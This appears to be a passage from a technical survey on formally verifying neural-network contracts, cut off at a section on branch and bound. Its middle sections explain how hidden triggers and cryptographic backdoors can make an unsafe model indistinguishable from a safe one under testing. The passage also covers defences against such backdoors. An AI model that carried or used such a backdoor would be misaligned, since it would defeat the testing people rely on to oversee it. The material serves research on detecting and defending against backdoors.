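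In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments, language models wrote programs to simulate a cart, working from recordings of random movements. A wall could stop the cart abruptly, but random movements rarely reached it. Whenever the recordings missed the wall, the model wrote a program without one, and the program passed a test against the same recordings. Planning software that relied on the program then drove the cart into the wall and kept it there, because the program wrongly predicted a high reward beyond the wall. Assuming a moderate rate bound, the tests could rule out such an error only in a region that contained 1.9 per cent of the planner's queries.

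Language models are poor candidates for grid proofs. Most of them are transformers, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that attention, their central operation, has no overall bound on its rate of change if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) trained transformers with such a bound. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21 per cent accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4 per cent required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. In the worked example, a bound that large would require a grid spacing of 10⁻²⁶⁵. The true rate may be far lower, but the proof can only use the bound.

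*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) adds that these bounds measure distances between the lists of numbers that represent tokens, not differences between texts. Two prompts may be close by this measure and still need different answers.

### Searching for a violation

When testers can't cover the domain, they can still search it for counterexamples. For neural networks they usually follow gradients, as Wu and Hilton did when looking for rare outputs. For a digit classifier, let h(x) be the score of the correct digit minus the highest other score, so the contract fails wherever h(x) ≤ 0. The search starts from an image in the domain and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers h. If the new image is outside the domain, the search moves it back to the edge. It repeats these steps, and testers often run it from several starting points.

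A single violating input refutes the contract, and anyone can check it by confirming that the input meets the precondition and running the network once. The annual competition for neural network verifiers relies on this check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that if one tool claims a proof and another claims a violation, the second must supply the violating input. The organisers then run the network on it themselves. In 2026 they also began to require that the input meet the precondition exactly. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, so a tool could "refute" a true contract with an input just outside the domain.

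Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a contract holds for every input. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to contain counterexamples that gradient searches would miss. The training pushed each network to mislabel certain chosen inputs by a small margin, while correctly labelling any nearby inputs that a search turned up. Zhou and colleagues then discarded every counterexample that a stronger search could find, which left 206. A tester relying on those searches would have found nothing wrong with any of these 206 false contracts. Because the counterexamples were planted deliberately, we can't infer from them how often ordinary training leaves violations this hard to find. Zhou and colleagues created them to expose faulty verifiers, and found bugs in three leading ones.

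### How many queries a proof needs

Choosing queries more cleverly cannot avoid this problem in general. Suppose a verifier can only query a function, and it approves a contract after trying every input in the domain except one, x*. If the function is then changed only at x*, so that its output there breaks the postcondition, the verifier will make the same queries, get the same answers and wrongly approve the contract. A sound verifier of this kind must therefore try every input before it approves a contract.

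Agarwal and colleagues write this bound as Ω(|D|) queries in the worst case, where |D| is the number of inputs in the domain D and Ω means "at least in proportion to". Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is a pass until the verifier reaches the bad input. Random choices don't help much either. If a function has one bad input in an unknown place, a verifier that tries m inputs misses it with probability 1 − m/|D|, so even trying half the domain gives only an even chance of finding it.

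For language models, the domain is usually enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and trying them all at a billion billion queries per second would take about 3 × 10²¹ years. But some programs use a model on a much smaller domain. If a program always sends the same text with one of 200 country names inserted, a tester can run all 200 prompts. Passing every test proves the promise for that program, as long as it always takes the most likely token and the results don't vary between machines.

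The argument assumes that the function could do anything at the untested input. A rate bound limits what it can do there, and so do the network's weights. A verifier can sometimes use the weights to prove a contract without running the network on each input.

### A hidden context

A single bad input may never come up in use. Srivastava, whose example of a self-driving car in snow appeared earlier, studied a more worrying case, in which the bad inputs are rare in testing but common in use. In this model, a network contains a hidden switch, z(x), which is 1 for some inputs, called triggers, and 0 for all others. An unsafe network behaves exactly like a safe one when the switch is 0 and differently when it is 1. The theorems use four more symbols:

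- ε is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in use is a trigger.
- L is the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs, where loss runs from 0 (good) to 1 (bad).
- m is the number of tests.

The tester wants to estimate the average loss in use. Under fixed testing, the tester draws m random inputs from the test distribution. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of them is a trigger, and the safe and unsafe networks give identical results. The tester must then report the same estimate for both, although their true losses differ by at least δL. Averaged over the two networks, the error in this case is at least half of δL. Srivastava's proof is slightly looser and shows that for at least one of the two networks, the expected error is at least

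(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

In the snow example, ε is 0.0001, δ is 0.2 and L is 1. After 3,000 tests, the expected error for one of the networks is at least 3.7 percentage points. After 30,000 tests, the bound falls to about 0.25 points, because the tests probably include some snow.

An adaptive tester can pick any input, and can do so after seeing the earlier results. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers over the domain with a random hash function, so that each new input has probability ε of being a trigger however the tester chose it. The chance of finding one in m queries is then at most mε, and the expected error is at least

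(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This result is much weaker than the one for fixed testing. Scattering the triggers makes them as rare in use as in testing, so δ no longer appears. With ε at 0.0001, the bound is at most 0.0025 percentage points, and a tester who assumed that every network was safe would be wrong by only about 0.01 percentage points on average. The result still matters for a contract that allows no violations, though, because clever querying finds scattered triggers no faster than random querying.

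Srivastava uses a cryptographic tool, the trapdoor one-way function, to make triggers both invisible in testing and common in use. Such a function F is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret, the trapdoor. Each input is a pair of n-bit strings (x, π), and it is a trigger if F(π) = x. A random pair is a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who has the trapdoor can calculate a matching π for any x and so make every input in use a trigger. In that case ε is almost 0 and δ is 1. If F is hard to reverse, no tester with realistic computing power can tell the safe network from the unsafe one noticeably better than by guessing.

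The theorem requires that the tester be unable to compute F even in the easy direction. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, compute x = F(π) and query the pair. Srivastava acknowledges that this condition is essential. Somebody must also have built F into the network and somebody must attach a matching π to the inputs in use. These conditions could fit an attack by a malicious supplier, but not a car encountering snow. Srivastava also says that the theorems concern worst-case networks and don't imply that typical trained models have hidden switches. Real models may also behave slightly differently when the switch is off, which testers could detect.

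Srivastava argues that testers therefore need other safeguards, including access to the network's internals. The supporting theorem is about a probe, a program that reads the internal values and guesses whether the switch is on. If the probe is right for a share α₀ of ordinary inputs and a share α₁ of triggers, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. To estimate the average loss in use to within t, with probability at least 1 − η, it is enough to have

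(18/(γ²t²)) ln(12/η)

samples from testing and the same number from use. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time, an error of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 62,000 of each.

The theorem doesn't show that internal access is what helps, because its tester also has samples from use, which testers in the other theorems lack. With those samples and a reliable grader, a tester could measure the average loss directly. By the inequality in Srivastava's proof, about 740 graded outputs would give the same precision without a probe. The tester would also need to know α₁, which takes a supply of known triggers to measure. The query bound is a better argument for internal access, since it doesn't apply to a verifier that can read the weights.

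### Undetectable backdoors

A dishonest developer could plant a hidden switch. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

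A developer can provably add a backdoor with a secret key to any classifier. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as does much of modern cryptography. Someone who read the weights might notice that the developer had added something, but still couldn't work out an input that triggers it.

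Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from an honest one, even given the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. The developer can run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

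This limits proofs as well as tests. Suppose an honest training method produces classifiers that small changes to the input never fool. A dishonest developer makes a copy that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from an honest classifier, but in which every input has a nearby counterexample. A sound verifier must reject the copy. If the verifier is also efficient, it must nearly always reject the honest classifier too, and so fail to prove a contract that is true.

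*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later showed that backdoors can also be undetectable in deeper networks under certain constraints, such as a fixed random first layer. Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one makes very different inputs produce almost the same output.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels in its training data. If a defender has the weights and as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used, they can repeat the attacker's training to get a model that recognises triggers. If the rule for triggers is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't teach it to the model either. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted this kind of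 reconstruction. The defender still needs examples of triggers, which ordinary testing may never produce.

Users may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's outputs. This neutralises backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the noise, but a developer who expects the defence can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

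In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) replace the original question with several random ones. They illustrate this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. Over 101 attempts with a new u each time, the majority answer has about a 99 per cent chance of being right, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when asked for it directly.

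The method depends on the structure of the task. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work for tasks where the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple functions of yes/no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. They also prove that no such defence can work without some assumption about the data. Nobody knows of a suitable structure for handwritten digits, where the label of one image doesn't follow from the labels of random others. Even where the method works, it gives answers like those of a clean model, which can still make ordinary mistakes.

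## What can a contract for a learned model say, and over which inputs?

Even a verifier that can read a network's weights needs the precondition P and the postcondition Q to be formulas about lists of numbers, such as pixel values and scores. Cordeiro and colleagues note that these formulas are usually linear, meaning that each one multiplies some of the numbers by constants, adds the results and compares the total with a limit. For a digit classifier, the condition that the picture shows a 7 does not fit this form, but the condition that 7 has the highest score does, because it amounts to nine comparisons between scores.

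Most contracts for neural networks require stable answers for inputs near a known example, consistent answers across several inputs or networks, or compliance with a numerical rule. Engineers can write these requirements without defining what an input shows.

### Local robustness

Suppose a person has labelled the image x̂ as a 7. A local robustness contract requires the same answer for every image close to it:

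for every x, if |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f labels x as 7.

If grey levels run from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.01 lets each pixel become lighter or darker by up to 1 per cent of the full range, and all 784 may change at once. For a network that returns a quantity rather than a label, the postcondition is that f(x) lies within some δ of f(x̂). Cordeiro and colleagues treat this as a refinement type for f, with the small region around x̂ as the input type. They add that a network can't learn the property from data alone, because the property covers images outside the data set.

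*Reluplex* (2017), which presents an early verifier, uses a slightly different definition, in which all inputs near x̂ must get whatever label the network gives x̂. A network that misclassifies x̂ as a 1 satisfies this definition if it also classifies all the nearby inputs as 1s. The Vehicle specification in Cordeiro and colleagues' work takes the label from the data set instead, so misclassifying x̂ itself violates the contract.

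Whoever writes the contract also has to choose ε, and no single value suits every input. *Reluplex* reports tests around five inputs to one collision-avoidance network. For three of them, the label never changed within a distance of 0.1. For the other two, it was stable within 0.025 but not within 0.05.

The region can have other shapes. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a camera shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Its designers calculated each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement. The contract then covers every combination of values within those ranges, including many images that no camera movement would produce.

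### Several runs or several networks

Some requirements concern how outputs relate to one another. A database program may use a network to estimate how many rows a query will match, and the estimate shouldn't fall when the query becomes broader. This property is monotonicity:

for every x and x′, if x ≤ x′ then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

A runtime check that tests one input and one output at a time will never find a violation of a monotonicity contract, because a counterexample is a pair of inputs. Ladner and colleagues list such contracts for some estimators and for a Collins Aerospace network that predicts how much longer an aircraft part will last. The aircraft contracts are local, meaning they start from one set of sensor readings and shift it by 5 to 20 per cent.

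Global robustness extends local robustness to the whole input space:

for every x and x′, if the distance between them is at most δ, then no output of f differs by more than ε.

A network whose outputs change at a rate of at most L has this property for every δ, with ε = L × δ. *Reluplex* describes a way to check the property by placing two copies of the network side by side, but the method succeeded only on small networks.

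The property makes sense for scores but not for labels. If someone turns a picture of a 1 into a picture of a 7 in tiny steps, the label has to change at some point, and the images just before and after the change are a counterexample. Any classifier that gives more than one label has such a counterexample. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version, confidence-based robustness, which allows such changes only near the boundary between two labels.

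Equivalence contracts require two networks, such as an original and a compressed copy, to agree. Exact agreement on every input is unrealistic, so researchers may let the outputs differ by up to ε or require only that the top-ranked labels match. They may also apply the contract only near known examples.

The usual file format for contracts, VNN-LIB, could at first describe only one run of one network, so users needed workarounds such as merging two copies into a larger network. Version 2.0, which the verification competition introduced in 2026, allows several networks and several runs in one contract.

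### Rules from the application: ACAS Xu

Engineers can sometimes state what a network should do in a particular situation. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose lookup table researchers compressed into 45 small networks. *Reluplex* describes an encounter between two aircraft with seven variables. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, which has five options, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The selected network takes the other five as inputs:

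- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v₁, the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- v₂, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

The network returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

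Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The angles put the intruder within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and its heading within 2.4 degrees of the opposite direction. At these speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second. The postcondition is weak because it rules out only one of the five advisories and permits a turn in either direction.

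The precondition is also narrower than its description in words. Headings run from −π to π, so a heading of −3.13 is as close to head-on as 3.13 but doesn't satisfy ψ ≥ 3.10. By volume, property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' input space, which is still infinitely many inputs.

*Reluplex* defines ten such properties. These are some of the results from 2017:

| Property | Situation | Required output | Result |
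|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, unresolved for 4 |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" not the worst-scoring advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
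| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Unresolved for the 1 network tested |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested |

A counterexample can mean that the contract is wrong rather than the network. The 35 failures of property 2 happened because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Engineers later judged this behaviour acceptable. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to reproduce, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

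Property 3 excludes the three networks for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least 60 seconds, presumably because a turn is often unnecessary then. The tutorial for Vehicle checks the property on one of these three networks and reports a counterexample. The counterexample's printed heading is 3.0999973, slightly below the required 3.10, so it would not count under the competition's 2026 rules. The tutorial's comments give the distance in metres and the speeds in metres per second, although the original uses feet. At 980 metres per second, the aircraft would be flying at nearly three times the speed of sound. The verifier can't detect this mistake because the formulas contain numbers without units.

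Rules can also come from physics. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that predicts how to run an electricity grid. Its contracts limit how far a prediction may violate conditions such as the balance of power at each junction and the capacity of each line. Engineers can calculate these violations from the input and output, just as they can check a square root by squaring it. The precondition covers only demand patterns close to one the grid is known to be able to meet.

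### A domain that nobody can write down

The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so engineers can describe a situation directly. A camera image is a list of pixel values. The natural contract for a pedestrian detector is

for every x, if Pedestrian(x) then f labels x "pedestrian".

The logic is simple, but nobody has a formula for Pedestrian(x), just as nobody has one for "the digit drawn in x". Such a formula would have to cover pedestrians in every posture, coat, street and kind of light, and exclude statues and posters. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, consider it impossible to formally characterise the set of images a camera can capture in a given situation.

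Researchers replace the set of pedestrian pictures with a set they can define. If they instead trained a second network to recognise pedestrians and used it as the precondition, a pedestrian picture that both networks miss would not count as a violation. They could also define the set by listing labelled photographs, but checking a finite list is just testing.

### Regions around known examples

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the most common substitute is a small region around each image in the training data. The contract then combines thousands of local robustness contracts, one per image.

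These regions leave out most pictures that people would call similar. If a picture has a sharp edge between black and white, moving it sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along the edge by 1, which is 100 times the allowed change when ε = 0.01. The shifted picture therefore falls outside the region even if nobody can see the difference.

A contract is harder to satisfy over a larger region. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the test photographs correctly, and a verifier proved the contract for 66.0 per cent. For a network trained for ε = 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

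In use, nearly every photograph is new and lies outside all the regions. A program could run a verifier around each new photograph, but without a human label it could prove only that the network's answer is stable, not that the answer is correct. The 66.0 per cent figure is therefore an estimate from a sample of photographs, with the usual limits of testing, even though each proof covers infinitely many images.

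Sentences have no equivalent of a slightly darker pixel. The safeNLP benchmark, also in the competition, uses paraphrases instead. One of its two data sets contains questions in which users ask whether they are talking to a robot, since EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. The other contains medical queries. For each sentence in the class that the network should recognise, the designers changed characters and words and had a language model write paraphrases. They represented each version as a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding, and drew the smallest box that holds all the versions. If lⱼ and uⱼ are the limits of the box, the contract is

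for every z, if lⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ uⱼ for each of the 30 coordinates, then the network puts z in the same class as the original sentence.

The 2026 competition used 1,080 of these boxes. A paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside its box. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, and it may contain a sentence with a different meaning, for which the contract would require the wrong answer. The proof covers only a small classifier with 128 hidden units, not the language model that produces the embeddings, which may map a user's question to an unexpected point.

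### Images from a generator

Another substitute describes images through a program that produces them. Let g be a generator, itself a trained network, which turns a few numbers z into an image. If Z is the set of allowed values of z, the contract is

for every z in Z, Q(f(g(z))).

The verifier can treat the generator g followed by f as one network with few inputs. In one benchmark, f steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent variation in the surroundings. Because position and heading are inputs, the contract can refer to them, and it requires f's output to stay close to a linear function of the generator's inputs. In another benchmark, the generator slants handwritten digits, and the classifier must still classify them correctly.

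A generator can cover larger and more realistic changes than a box of pixel values can, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If its training images all showed a dry taxiway, it may never produce a wet one. It may also produce images that no camera would record, so a counterexample may not matter in practice. Somebody has to show from samples that the generated images resemble real ones, because no formula defines the real ones.

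### Preconditions inferred from the model

Ahmed and colleagues derive the precondition from the trained network. Their tool, DeepInfer, starts with a condition on the output, such as a score of at least 0.95, and works backwards through the layers to a condition on each input. The idea comes from Dijkstra's method for ordinary programs, which calculates the weakest precondition, meaning the least demanding condition on the input that guarantees the postcondition.

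A layer usually has no exact inverse, so DeepInfer approximates one. It then counts how often validation examples violate the condition on each input, and uses the average count as a threshold. For a new case, it compares how many inputs fall above and below the threshold, and classifies the network's prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Because of the approximation and the threshold, the result is a heuristic and not a proof.

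Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 models that make predictions about diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit. They report that it accepted 98 per cent of the correct predictions from the more accurate models, but it also accepted most of the wrong ones. For one diabetes model, DeepInfer accepted 118 of 119 correct predictions and 33 of 34 wrong ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct predictions accepted with the share of accepted predictions that are correct, was 0.87, the same as if it had accepted every prediction. For one of the bank models, it accepted 51 per cent of the correct predictions and 46 per cent of the wrong ones. The exact numbers are uncertain because another table in the same work lists 108 accepted predictions for the diabetes model instead of 151.

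Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between violations of the precondition and wrong predictions. They seem to have calculated it from the totals for each model. The bank models have high totals of both, at least partly because their test set has 2,116 cases, while the diabetes set has 153.

Even calculating the weakest precondition exactly would not solve the problem. For "the score is at least 0.95", it is the set of inputs that score at least 0.95, and anyone can test whether an input belongs to that set by running the network. The set contains the cases where the network is confident, but no calculation on the weights alone can establish which patients have diabetes.

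### Perception contracts

Astorga and colleagues describe the network's errors instead of its input images. In the systems they study, a network estimates a vehicle's state, such as its distance from the middle of the lane, from a camera image. An ordinary program, the controller, steers using the estimate. A perception contract gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of acceptable estimates.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) states the definition as two conditions. R is a set of safe states that the vehicle would never leave if its estimates were perfect.

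- Conformance: for every state x in R, and every combination of weather and lighting under consideration, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every estimate in M(x), the controller's response keeps the vehicle in R.

If both conditions hold and the vehicle starts in R, it stays in R.

As a simple example, suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the middle of its lane. Its true offset is d, the network's estimate is y, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimate. The new offset is d − y/2, which lies between −1 and 1 exactly when

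2(d − 1) ≤ y ≤ 2(d + 1).

When the car is in the middle, d is 0 and the estimate may be wrong by up to 2 metres in either direction. When the car is at the right-hand edge, d is 1 and y must be at least 0, so the network may place the car at most 1 metre too far to the left. Astorga and colleagues likewise observe that in real lane-keeping, a vehicle in mid-lane can tolerate larger errors than one near the edge. A fixed error limit would be stricter than necessary in the middle or too lax near the edge.

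Correctness concerns the controller and the vehicle's motion, both of which engineers can model, so standard tools can prove it. Conformance still covers every image the camera might take, and Astorga and colleagues say it can only be tested. In an earlier work on the same idea, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues also expected full verification of perception models to remain difficult. The argument therefore still involves the undefined set of images, but testers can measure conformance wherever they know the vehicle's true position. Such tests can reveal more than watching for accidents, because an error that is harmless on a dry road but would be dangerous on a wet one may violate the contract.

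As *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) explains, a very large M is easy for the network to satisfy but may be useless for proving that the system is safe. Astorga and colleagues find a suitable M automatically from labelled images. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that allows all the network's estimates on those images. A verifier then looks for an allowed estimate that would take the vehicle out of R. If the verifier finds one, the algorithm revises the formula. They applied this method to an electric vehicle that follows lanes and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

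Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, also work out the conditions under which a contract holds. Their example is an aircraft that lands by camera. The method fits M to samples, then checks whether the aircraft would converge on its planned path despite the errors that M allows. If not, it narrows the range of lighting or snow and repeats the check. The final range becomes part of the precondition. An operator can measure light and snow, which is much easier than defining a picture of a runway.

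Their definition requires conformance in every state and environment, but they estimate it from samples. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the true share of conforming estimates is at most ε below the share in the sample, Li and colleagues use

ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, or about 15,000 for 95 per cent confidence and a gap of 1 percentage point. The formula assumes that the samples played no part in choosing M, whereas the published algorithm fits M to the same samples. Even a 99 per cent share would leave gaps. The landing in their example takes about 230 seconds, so with one estimate per second, two or three estimates per landing would fall outside M on average.

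Other work tightens the error bounds or checks them in use. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets a separate statistical bound for each region of the state space, because the error varies with the state. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) tests whether the system model that engineers verified is still valid where they deploy the system.

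### Testing whether an input is in the domain

A caller can rely on a contract only if the input satisfies the precondition. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, a program can test the precondition with a few comparisons. If the precondition covers regions around known images, the program can measure the distance to each stored image, but a new photograph will almost always fall outside every region. If it covers the images a generator can produce, the program would have to search for generator inputs that reproduce the camera image, and a real photograph will hardly ever match exactly.

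Developers therefore often use a test that is itself learned from data. Ahmed and colleagues describe an earlier method that derives a "safety envelope" from the training data, which is the same for every model trained on those data, regardless of the model's quality. They also compared DeepInfer with SelfChecker, a tool that compares a network's internal values on a new input with those on training data. SelfChecker stopped with an error on five of the 29 models and, for each of 15 others, gave the same verdict on every prediction. Its developers explained that they had evaluated it on image networks with more than eight layers. The 29 models were small and used tables of numbers, so they were probably outside the tool's domain.

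A learned test needs a contract too, which is that every input the test accepts is in the domain D. D is still undefined, so the evidence for the test can only come from samples. The network and the test may also fail together, because an unusual image may cause errors in both.

Another difficulty with perception contracts is that M(x) depends on the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know while driving. Miao and colleagues reverse the contract by considering, for a given estimate y, every state x for which y is in M(x). If the network conforms to the contract, the true state is among them, and the controller can act on the most dangerous one. For example, if the network estimates that the car in front is 20 metres away and the contract allows errors of up to 5 metres, the controller brakes as if the distance were 15 metres.

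Calculating this set directly was too complex, so they trained a second neural network to estimate it. They tested the correction on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios, in different weather, in which the original system became unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and increased the time to complete the corrected scenarios by only 2.8 per cent on average. They attribute the 12 failures to the estimated set, which did not always contain the true state.

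False alarms limit how strict a test can be. Suppose one camera image in 10,000 is outside the domain, and a test catches every such image but also rejects 1 per cent of the rest. About 99 per cent of its alarms will be false, and at 30 images per second it will raise a false alarm roughly every three seconds.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, and that a monitor hand control to a simpler, verified controller when it detects unsafe behaviour. The rest of the program must be able to handle "unknown" as an output. The paper treats contracts for learned components as records of assumptions and expected properties, not as guarantees in themselves.

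### Contracts on library calls

Programmers also use "contract" for rules about calling a machine-learning library. These rules concern the code that builds and runs a model, not the model's behaviour. In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) extracted 413 such contracts from 1,565 Stack Overflow posts about TensorFlow, Scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch.

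The most common rules restrict a single argument or the order of calls. For example, a program must call `fit`, which trains a model, before it calls `predict`. The `data_format` argument of a Keras function that shrinks images must match the order in which the program stores an image's height, width and colour channels. These rules don't restrict the model's predictions, so a program can follow all of them while its digit classifier reads every 7 as a 1.

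The conditions in these examples are easy to define, unlike the set of pedestrian pictures, and ordinary code can check them before training starts. Such checks are useful because violating a condition doesn't always cause a crash. Khairunnesa and colleagues note that it may only slow the program or make its results statistically invalid.

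## How is a contract proved for every input in its domain?

To prove a contract, a verifier usually starts from the opposite claim:

there is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(x, f(x)) is false.

The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the domain whose output violates the contract. If it can show that none exists, the contract holds for the whole domain. As Ladner and colleagues explain, each file in the annual verification competition describes what would count as a counterexample, and a tool proves the contract by showing that nothing fits the description.

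Gradient searches also look for counterexamples, but they can't show that none exists. A verifier can show this by using the weights to reason about many inputs at once.

### A network with two hidden neurons

The following network is small enough to verify by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The precondition is that x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so the domain is a square. The postcondition is f ≥ 0. A counterexample would be a point in the square where f is negative.

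f passes a few tests, with outputs of 1 at (0.5, 0.5), 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 0). Even a grid of tests can't prove the contract, because f is 0 along the whole bottom edge of the square, where x₂ = 0, which leaves no margin for f to vary between grid points.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes a range for each neuron, one layer at a time:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.
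- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so after ReLU it lies between 0 and 1.
- f is the first result minus the second, so it lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The true range of f is 0 to 2. The lower bound of −1 neither proves the contract nor refutes it. For f to reach −1, x₁ + x₂ would have to be 0 at the same point where x₁ − x₂ is 1, but the first happens only at (0, 0) and the second only at (1, 0). The interval bound is loose because it is computed from each neuron's range separately, without using the fact that both neurons depend on the same two inputs.

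This method is sound because the computed range always contains every value the network can produce. A lower bound of 0 or higher would therefore have proved the contract. The method isn't complete, since it can fail to prove a true contract, and running it longer doesn't help. It is fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice. But in a deep network, each layer's ranges start from the overestimates of the layer before, and the final range is often too wide to be useful.

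### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps a formula in x₁ and x₂ for each neuron. The first neuron's input is never negative, so its output is exactly x₁ + x₂. Verification researchers call such a neuron stable. The second neuron is unstable, because its input z = x₁ − x₂ can have either sign. No single straight line matches ReLU from −1 to 1, but one can lie above it. The line through (−1, 0) and (1, 1) gives

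ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2.

For an input between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Since f subtracts the second neuron, replacing that neuron with something larger gives a lower bound on f:

f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

This expression is smallest at (0, 0), where it equals −0.5. The bound has improved from −1 to −0.5 but still doesn't prove the contract. Like interval bounds, the method is sound but not complete.

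When a network adds an unstable neuron's output instead of subtracting it, a lower bound on f needs a line below ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 works, but the best slope depends on the rest of the network. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradients to choose these slopes.

Other tools use zonotopes, which write every quantity in terms of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. Here x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, so the second neuron's input is 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂. Each unstable neuron adds one more variable for the approximation error. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through a network that has the same two hidden neurons but adds their outputs. Its analysis gives a range of 0 to 3, while the true range is 0 to 2. Its approximation of ReLU is wider than necessary, and the tightest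 one of this type gives 0 to 2.5. For f, the tightest one gives −0.5 to 2, the same range as the straight lines.

### Branch and bound

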